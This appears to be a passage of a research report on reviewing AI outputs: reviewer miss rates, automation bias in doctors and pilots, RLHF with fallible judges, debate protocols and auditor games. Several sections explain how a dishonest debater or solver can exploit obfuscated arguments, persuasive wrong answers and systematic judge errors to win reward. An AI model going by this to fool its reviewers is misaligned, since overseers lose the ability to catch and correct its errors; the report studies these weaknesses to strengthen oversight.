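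The model assumes that the chance of finding a remaining error in the next minute stays the same throughout the check. The reviewer stops when another minute of checking is no longer worth the time, which always happens when 0.85% of outputs still contain an undetected error. As long as the AI system's error rate is above that level, improving the system saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. To reduce that number, the company must make errors easier to find or give missed errors more weight relative to checking time.

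Lijo's example values would not meet Goal 2. At a threshold of 0.85%, 8.5 harmful deletions per 1,000 requests get through, so the economically best check stops only 1.5 of the 10 harmful requests. For one per 1,000 to be the economically best result, c − R would have to be 5 ÷ 0.001 = 5,000 minutes. With the same repair time, meeting Goal 2 is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful deletion does damage equivalent to about 84 working hours. A single reviewer would then spend 11.5 minutes on every request.

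The calculation also assumes that the reviewer takes the later harm into account, although someone else often suffers it. If the company judges Ben by the number of requests he handles, and only its customers suffer from lost records, c is close to zero for him. A nominal review then serves his interests best, even if he is neither tired nor biased.

#### Too much trust

Reviewers may also be wrong about the error rate. Lijo shows that a reviewer who underestimates it checks less and lets more errors through, regardless of how the chance of finding errors changes over time. In the example above, if the system's real error rate is above 8.5%, a reviewer who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the additional errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten loses only 7 minutes, so too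 much distrust does less harm than too much trust.

Before a company stops checking outputs, it needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident the rate is below 0.85%, the company would have to audit 352 outputs and find no errors. For the 0.1% threshold that Goal 2 implies, it would have to audit about 3,000.

#### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions with language models as both writers and reviewers. Each draft contained nine financial figures for three companies, and some drafts had one deliberately inserted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' official filings. It was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and that an undetected error would waste 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average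 when more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked up more figures as the rate rose. The increase came almost entirely from switching from no lookups to all nine, whereas the model predicts a gradual rise. At an error rate of 2%, about three quarters of the reviews included no lookups. At 5%, just over half included all nine, and at 10% and above, all of them did.

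In another part of the test, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it made at least one lookup in all 40 reviews and let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final texts contained a wrong figure. Understating the rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later damage, based on the time values in the instructions.

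The model missed errors only in reviews where it had not looked up a line that would have exposed them. In all 20 reviews where it looked up such a line, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat claims about the writer's record as unverified hardly helped, as 17.5% of the texts still contained an error. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the model labeled the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing.

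The experiment supports the prediction that too much trust makes review faster and worse, at least for this one AI reviewer. As Lijo notes, it doesn't show how people would behave. The instructions also gave the exact costs, which a human reviewer would rarely know. The experiment leaves open whether better AI systems reduce undetected errors, because a full check took only nine lookups and found every seeded error. A reviewer is much less likely to inspect a list of 412 records completely.

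### Which figures come from measurements

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Miss rates, skipping and harmful requests in the database example | Invented |
| THERP's degrees of dependence | Set without a documented basis, according to Yang and Park |
| The reviewer's fatigue in Turan | Assumed |
| Risk scores in Turan | Produced by rules and a language model for 125 actions |
| Checking time and error costs in Lijo | Assumed |
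| The AI reviewer's lookups and undetected errors in Lijo | Measured for one model |

Yang and Park have begun to replace THERP's assumptions about dependence with measurements. They used records of students starting up a simulated reactor, because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. They estimated the degree of dependence between two successive actions by counting how often the first failed and how often both did. For example, if the first fails in four trials and both fail in two, the degree of dependence is about 50%.

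For the eight pairs of actions in the table, the estimates range from 20% to 100%. All are above THERP's moderate level of 14.3%, which suggests analysts who choose a low or moderate level may be too optimistic. But each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. In the example with four failures, one more joint failure would raise the estimate from 50% to 75%. The table also contains only pairs that failed together at least once, which pushes the estimates up.

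Another problem is that the method assumes every participant carried out both actions, but some rows seem to combine different numbers of trials. One row lists a failure rate of 25% and a total of 15 trials, but no whole number of failures out of 15 gives 25%. Yang and Park also had to take the independent error probability of 0.1% from another method.

Above all, Yang and Park measured dependence between one person's successive actions, not between two people's actions. In a statistical analysis they call preliminary, they found less dependence when the two actions took place in different windows of the control software. This might be a reason to give Anna and Ben different displays, but they did not test that in the experiment.

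An older report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists four ways to estimate human error probabilities: expert judgement, training simulator data, models of human performance, and operating records. For a newer method, the NRC also collected results from psychological experiments and other industries. Error probabilities therefore often combine measurements with opinions, and an analyst who uses one for an approval gate should find out whether it is based on measurements, opinions or both.

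Human reliability methods need testing too. The NRC compared several of them with its guidance on good practice. A comparison like this can show that a method leaves out something important, such as dependence, but not whether its probabilities are right. To test the probabilities, analysts must predict how often people will make certain errors before researchers observe crews in a simulator. Kelly and Boring's history of the field lists such a benchmarking project at Halden, a research reactor site in Norway, from 2006 to 2010.

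Even simulator studies cannot confirm very small error probabilities. If 15 crews perform a task without error, the true error probability could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, so the result cannot show whether a prediction of 1 in 100 is more accurate than one of 1 in 10,000. Such a study can still test whether analysts recognise which tasks are hard and why, and whether different analysts using the same method reach similar results.

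Reviewers' miss rates are easier to test because they are probably much higher. If a reviewer misses 10 of 100 seeded errors, the true miss rate for errors of that kind lies between about 5% and 18%. That range is narrow enough to correct a badly wrong assumption about one reviewer. To estimate the dependence between Anna's and Ben's misses, the company would have to give both reviewers the same seeded errors and count how many of Anna's misses Ben also makes. With 100 seeded errors and a miss rate of 10%, that estimate would rest on only about ten cases.

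## Training AI with judges who make mistakes

If Ben approves a harmful deletion, the company loses the records on that list. If the agent's developer also trains the agent on Ben's decisions, the mistake makes the agent more likely to propose the same kind of deletion to Ben and to every other reviewer.

### How verdicts become a training signal

Developers often train AI systems through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their judgments. The developers then adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher. People judge only a small sample of the outputs, and the reward model repeats their mistakes on outputs that nobody has read. Researchers in this field call the reviewer a *judge*, and in many experiments the judge is an AI model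 standing in for a person.

Missed errors do more damage in training than false alarms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a sound answer only withholds a reward.

Training also changes which errors the judge has to find. Suppose that 110 of the agent's 1,000 requests are harmful. Of these, 100 contain an obvious error, and Ben approves only 10% of them. The other 10 include accounts closed during 2020, an error he never notices. He approves every sound request. The developer then retrains the agent twice, each time to produce requests in the same proportions as the ones Ben just approved.

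| Stage | Obvious errors per 1,000 requests | Hidden errors per 1,000 requests | Ben's miss rate | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 10 | 18% | 20 |
| After one round | 11 | 11 | 55% | 12 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 11 | 92% | 11 |

The agent has improved a great deal, but further rounds will not bring the last column below 11. Ben's miss rate has risen fivefold, although he judges exactly as before. The company therefore cannot safely use a miss rate measured before training in a calculation for Goal 2 afterwards. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that when developers optimise any system for human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

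### Random and systematic errors

A judge makes a *random error* by chance, for example through a moment's inattention. A *systematic error* recurs on every item of a certain kind, like Ben's failure to see accounts closed during 2020.

Random errors slow training down but leave its direction intact. If a judge errs at random on 10% of items, sound answers win approval 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, so training still favours sound answers. In general, the difference between the two approval rates is

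1 − miss rate − false alarm rate

which stays positive as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. For a kind of error that the judge always misses, the difference is zero at best. If the judge also rejects some of the sound alternatives, it is negative, and training pushes the model towards the error.

Adding judges helps only against random errors. If five independent judges each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong when at least three of them err:

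10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

With 15 such judges, the figure falls to about 0.003%. But if all five share a mistaken belief about an item, the majority is wrong every time, and adding judges with the same belief doesn't help. Real panels probably combine both kinds of error. Suppose every judge misjudges the same 2% of items and errs independently on the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. The majority is then wrong on 2.5% of items with five judges and 2.0% with 15. As with dependence between two reviewers, shared errors can't be detected from individual error rates.

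*Reliability amplification*, an early proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, aims to reduce an AI system's failure rate by running several copies and combining their answers. It is part of a larger plan in which an overseer splits a hard question into easier parts and gives them to copies of the system. Splitting a question creates more chances for failure. If an answer needs ten parts and each fails 1% of the time, the whole fails almost 10% of the time. If three copies answer each part and fail independently, a majority vote lowers the failure rate to 0.03% per part and 0.3% for the whole. But copies of one model may not fail independently. If all three misunderstand a term in the same way, they will give the same wrong answer, and the majority vote won't correct it.

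### Debate before a judge

In *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other, a judge decides who wins, and developers train both systems to win. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it, so that honesty would be the winning strategy.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate between AI systems with a large change to a program. One AI system writes the code and the other looks for faults. They argue about one function, then about one step in it, and finally about which version of a library the company uses. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

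#### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a judge needs to check very little under certain assumptions. In one of their protocols, debater A writes out every step of a solution, debater B names a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge answers the same number of questions however long the solution is. The honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

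The theorem applies only if people could have verified the solution by reading all of it, given enough time. It also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. It models the judge as an oracle, like the human in Chiodo and colleagues' grades of human involvement, but here the oracle's answers define what counts as correct.

Another protocol allows for judges who do not always give the same answer. In the example, debater A has to exclude clearly flawed studies from a review of research on caffeine and learning. A states the probability that a human would call a given study flawed, say 75%. If debater B objects, human raters judge the study. A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise B wins.

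The theorem for this protocol treats every human answer as an independent random draw. It also limits how much small changes in the answers' probabilities can affect the final result. If no answer's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the final probability may shift by at most K points, where K is a fixed factor. Under these conditions, the honest side wins at least 60% of debates. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates would raise accuracy to about 98%.

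The number of questions does not grow with the length of the task, but it is very large. With the constants printed in the protocol and K = 1, the judge would have to answer a single disputed question roughly 20 million times. This figure is not an estimate for a practical system, because the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants and the theorem concerns how the required work grows with task length. It does show that the theorem cannot be applied directly to a panel of five raters.

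#### Prover-estimator debate

A dishonest debater can exploit the splitting of a question into smaller ones. For example, the debater might claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two primes, then divide the possible factors into intervals and assert that each interval contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so one of these assertions must be false. But the honest debater cannot find out which, because nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

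Prover-estimator debate changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The *prover* answers the question and splits the argument into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose estimate seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.
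5. The human verdict shows how far off the last estimate was. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if the predicted direction was right, and loses if it was wrong.

With 100 intervals, the estimator can give each one a 1% chance of containing a hidden factor. The prover cannot point to an interval where this estimate is badly wrong, so it gets almost no reward for obfuscation. The prover also gets smaller rewards along the way for exposing estimates that contradict earlier ones.

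Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results in a July 2026 version that corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The first is that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. The second is that an honest prover can win, but only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of its subclaims. The protocol rejects a correct argument if the prover knows only unstable ways to make it.

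### What the theorems guarantee when the judge errs

Random errors do little harm to doubly-efficient debate in the version with varying answers, because the theorem allows for them. The version with fixed answers lacks this protection, so one wrong verdict on the disputed step decides the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits a judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question's input. This saves the judge time but leaves little room for error. If a judge had to read 20 bits and misread each with a probability of 1%, 18% of debates would contain a misreading.

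When raters make systematic errors, the theorem with varying answers remains true but is less useful. It guarantees only that debate reaches the conclusion people would have reached by checking everything themselves. Suppose 80% of raters wrongly believe that the client's word "inactive" covers suspended customers. The debater who predicts 80% wins, so the debate reproduces the raters' mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still find the right answer if the judge is wrong about some questions.

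The theorem on prover-estimator debate assumes a judge with fixed answers. Random errors should still matter little over many debates, because the final payoff is proportional to the verdict and the errors average out, but systematic errors do not. If the judge always accepts a certain false claim, an estimator loses by calling the claim false and avoids that loss by predicting the judge's mistake. The prover can steer the debate towards such claims because it chooses where the debate goes next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave protection against systematic human error to future work.

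Stability limits the damage from errors that are individually unlikely. An argument is ρ-stable (rho) if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated. For a proof with 100 indispensable steps, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error per step raises the limit on the proof's chance of failure to 100%. The formula gives no protection on a subclaim that the judge always gets wrong, because ε is then 100%.

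In doubly-efficient debate, human judges take part only during training. After deployment, developers trust debater A's output unless debater B objects. If both debaters have learned to predict the same human mistake, B has no incentive to object.

### Experiments with AI models as judges

Elasky and colleagues tested whether an AI critic helps a weaker AI judge recognise wrong answers. A stronger model, the *proposer*, solved a task and argued for its solution. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, the judge heard only from the proposer. In the debate condition, a critic using the same model as the proposer also saw the solution and said whether it agreed. The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 coloured-grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with known answers.

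The table shows how the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column covers the correct verdicts that the team reviewed and gives the share in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
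| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the judges' false approvals of wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false alarms barely increased. The gain for the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. A single critique achieved almost the whole benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

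In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judges also checked less once they had a critic's opinion, and instead summarised what the critic said. This resembles a nominal review, though the judge was a machine. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend testing in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. However, five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability. The experiment measured the quality of verdicts but did not train any model on them.

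Accurate verdicts don't prove that the training signal is good. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever the AI system says. If the system happens to be honest, this judge is nearly always right, but a lie would earn just as much reward. A database procedure that meets Goal 2 only because the agent is reliable has the same weakness. The benchmark therefore measures how much more reward a system earns for defending the true answer than for defending the false one.

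In a test on 100 school mathematics questions with gpt-4o-mini as judge, debate gave honesty the largest advantage. A procedure modelled on RLHF, in which the judge reads one side's argument, did no better than a judge that ignored the argument. Consultancy, in which the judge could also question the one-sided adviser, did worse than both, perhaps because the conversation made this judge easier to manipulate. The test is too small to rank the methods with confidence, but it gives a reason to doubt that more contact with a persuasive system always improves a judge.

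*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why judges' accuracy may fall on harder questions. Judges may simply struggle more, or false or questionable claims may start to help debaters win. In the second case, training would make the debaters worse. A judge may also reject a wrong solution because of an error it does not contain, and researchers who count only verdicts would record this as a success. Recchia and colleagues therefore built five datasets in which experts marked the actual errors, covering areas such as medicine, mathematics and programming.

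### Random review of answers that nobody flagged

Developers can have an AI auditor screen answers so that a judge sees only the suspicious ones. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses such an arrangement as a game between a *solver*, which answers questions, and an *auditor*, which decides whether an answer needs a thorough check. In the paper, a system has an "incentive" for a behaviour if training makes that behaviour more likely.

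A persuasive but wrong answer may earn the solver something extra, since training on human feedback often rewards a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance. Checking deters wrong answers if

share of answers checked × (reward for passing − reward after being caught) > gain from a wrong answer

In an invented example with a gain of 1 and a difference of 5 between the two rewards, the auditor has to check more than 20% of answers. Raising the difference to 10 halves the necessary share. But once the solver gives mostly sound answers, checking brings the auditor mainly costs and false alarms. Training then makes the auditor check less, and wrong answers pay again. The two sides balance when the share of sound answers is

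(reward for a catch − cost of a check) ÷ (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

If the values in the formula are 9, 1 and 1, in that order, the share of sound answers is 80%. The formula does not include the solver's penalty, so a harsher penalty reduces checking but does not change this share. In practice, the two systems may not settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training.

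Another remedy in a screening protocol is for the judge to review every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. With a random share of 15% and a difference of 10 between the rewards, the solver loses 1.5 on average for a wrong answer, which exceeds the gain of 1 even if the auditor flags nothing. The developer can also use the random sample to check how well the auditor works. If the judge finds no error in 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged answers contain an error the judge would recognise.

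The last condition is essential because the judge's errors multiply the deterrent by 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate. With a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the deterrent falls from 1.5 to 1.05, which is barely enough to discourage wrong answers. If the miss rate rises to 30% and the false alarm rate stays the same, it falls to 0.9, which is too little. For an error that the judge never notices, there is no deterrent even if the judge reviews every answer, and the sample will show no sign of a problem.

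Random review also does not protect every individual case. If 15% of unflagged answers are reviewed, the judge never sees 85% of the wrong ones. This may be acceptable during training, which aims to shape behaviour over thousands of examples, but a gate that worked this way would violate Goal 1 in the database example.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their adjustable rewards on programming tasks. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose a fault. Code counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's own tests. The experiment involved no human judges and did not examine mistaken verdicts. With adjustable rewards, the share of tasks with a wrong solution fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. On a different set of tasks, the share was 57% with adjustable rewards and 84% with one of the fixed schemes. Part of the improvement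 came from the solver declining more often, and it completed fewer of these tasks than under that fixed scheme. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Questions on which experts disagree

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that such methods can deal with the hardest judgements. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe, and people review the results. One of the group, Irving, is an inventor of debate. They argue for their view but did not test it in an experiment of their own.

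Bowkis and colleagues start with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a test on a small model shows about a much larger one. Debate and similar methods split a task into subtasks, but some subtasks will have the same problems, and experts will disagree about them. The researchers say existing methods assume that one person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly.

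Correct answers to the subtasks may still lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each indicate a new AI system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Treating the papers as independent, like treating several reviewers as independent, would make a joint failure look almost impossible. To take an invented figure, if the theory has a 5% chance of being false and all ten papers mislead when it is false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%. AI agents may make this worse because copies of one model share training data and weights, and because the agents can produce more papers than anyone can compare.

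Scientists in other fields correct such mistakes over time through new experiments. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

The work on debate contains partial answers. Doubly-efficient debate with varying answers does not need experts to agree, because the debaters predict what share of raters will say yes. This represents the disagreement accurately but does not show which side is right. Stable arguments tolerate dependent errors as long as each error is unlikely, but this helps little if everything rests on one false theory. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is useful whenever people judge the parts more reliably than the whole. They also point to techniques for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, such as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams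 of linked probabilities.

Researchers don't yet know whether people judge the parts of a task more reliably than the whole, but they can test it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge but a layperson cannot. Researchers can then treat the expert's verdict as the correct answer and measure how much closer a method brings laypeople to it. If laypeople all make the same mistake on the whole task, researchers can also check whether they still make it on the parts.

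## Experiments with planted errors

Researchers measure a reviewer's miss rate by mixing AI outputs that contain planted errors with sound ones and counting how many of those errors the reviewer misses. The sound outputs also let them measure the false alarm rate.

To test a change to the procedure, researchers assign reviewers at random to the old or the new version. If the two groups' results differ by more than chance would produce, the change is probably the cause.

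### Planting an error

Realistic errors are hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built a test set of clinical notes by removing one fact from each note. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the team tried to remove every trace of a fact, its checks rejected 44% of the attempts, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Such notes are poor tests of a reviewer, who misses very little by passing a note that still contains the fact and can easily spot an error that leaves an awkward gap.

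The test material may also contain errors that nobody planted. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. An experimenter who treated such notes as faultless would count a reviewer's correct objection as a false alarm.

Miss rates also depend on the type of error. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. They then tested whether AI judges, which vendors use to check such notes, would score a flawed note below the intact version. The judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when content was added or altered, but in 50% to 63% when content was omitted, where chance is 50%.

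People may not share AI models' weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues report that in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. AI models and people may therefore overlook different things, which makes the models poor substitutes for human participants in these experiments.

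### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to fully process what they have. It also cites a study in which wrong alerts from prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall.

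Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were always right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

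| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI support reduced accuracy below the level without AI. According to the review, correct support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. This must refer to odds, unless fewer than one in ten decisions were right without help.

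Language models give advice in fluent prose, and doctors can usually choose whether to ask for it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial to measure automation bias under these conditions, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received a version in which the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six.

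Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

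These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six cases came with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group scored about 62% on the altered ones, since 84.9% and 61.7% average to 73.3%. The same calculation for the leading diagnosis also gives about 62%, compared with 90.5% in the first group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

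The trial shows that training of this kind does not prevent automation bias. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have done without it.

The missing comparison matters because a difficult case can mislead both the doctor and the machine. Someone who counted only how often doctors agreed with a wrong suggestion would also blame automation bias for mistakes the doctors would have made without the suggestion. Similarly, at the database company, Ben may miss the agent's mistakes even if he never sees its summary, because an ambiguous work order can mislead them both.

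### People who check an agent's work

Checking an AI agent means examining a long series of actions as well as an answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The errors came from real runs of the agent, but the researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the errors that participants missed, as in a planted-error experiment.

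In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it along the way. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes. The hardest task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 answers were wrong, six of them because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them arrived at the correct answer.

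Several participants had doubts but did not follow them up. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added, and the participant believed the log although the browser showed only two.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions. A "citation" display explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would bring no guests. Each participant judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each display.

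| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification but took a third longer than with the other displays. The comparison is weak because each display was paired with different tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart made that process easy to see, but the errors were usually in how the agent carried out a step, which the flowchart did not show.

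For the third study, the team added the specification to the agent's full record of steps and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one, and half of each set were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement.

Only one set of counts fits the published averages. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new interface's whole gain came from false alarms, which fell from two in 24 to none. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271, although the sample is too small to rule out chance.

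Participants were also more confident in their mistakes with the new interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old interface. One possible cause is the green check mark beside each requirement that the agent reported as complete, which appeared even when the agent's report was wrong. The summary "412 inactive accounts" could mislead Anna and Ben in the same way.

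A miss rate of 46% (11 of 24 judgements) is far higher than the 10% used in the calculations for Goal 2, but the sample is small. Even if the judgements were independent, the true rate could lie between about 28% and 65%.

### Order, second reviewers and accountability

A simple change to the procedure is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it first. This happened with both laypeople and experienced clinicians, though the researchers had expected it less of the clinicians. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw the model's explanation first.

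Less deference should reduce misses when the AI is wrong, but it can also cause more false alarms when the AI is right. A measure of deference does not show how these two effects balance. The added time depends on the task. A doctor who makes a full diagnosis before looking at the AI's answer loses much of the time the AI could save. In the database example, the change adds little time, because the gate only has to show Anna and Ben the list and the work order before the agent's summary.

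Adding a second reviewer costs more and does not always help. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews (*Aircrews and Automation Bias*, 2001). Neither training about automation bias nor on-screen prompts to verify information had an effect. Two pilots who rely on the same display can easily make the same mistake, and each may expect the other to check.

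Reviewers who tend to miss different errors should do better as a pair, though the evidence here comes from AI systems. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several models and two commercial tools look for them. The best system found 71 errors, and the others caught 22 of the 29 it missed. All seven errors that no system found were omissions, which fits the results on clinical notes.

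Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when one objection is enough to stop an item. If two reviewers each independently reject 10% of sound requests, together they stop 19%. A second reviewer also roughly doubles the reviewing time, unless they review only part of the work.

Accountability has better experimental support, though from an older and simpler setting. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

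If the company holds Ben responsible only for the harmful deletions he lets through an approval gate, he can protect himself by rejecting every request that looks unusual. He would miss fewer harmful requests but raise more false alarms. The company would have to assess both error rates to avoid rewarding one kind of mistake.

### Explanations and accuracy ratings

Developers often add explanations so reviewers can check an AI system's reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis concluding that explanations help only if engaging with them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and the reviewer has a reason to scrutinise the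 output.

These conditions fit the results with Magentic-UI. The agent's full record contained enough information to find many errors, but participants found it long and repetitive. The short displays were easier to read but mostly showed why the answer seemed right. An explanation reduces misses only if it leads the reviewer to where an error would be visible. For the database, showing the latest closing date beside the cut-off date in the work order is more useful than a sentence about why the agent considers the accounts inactive.

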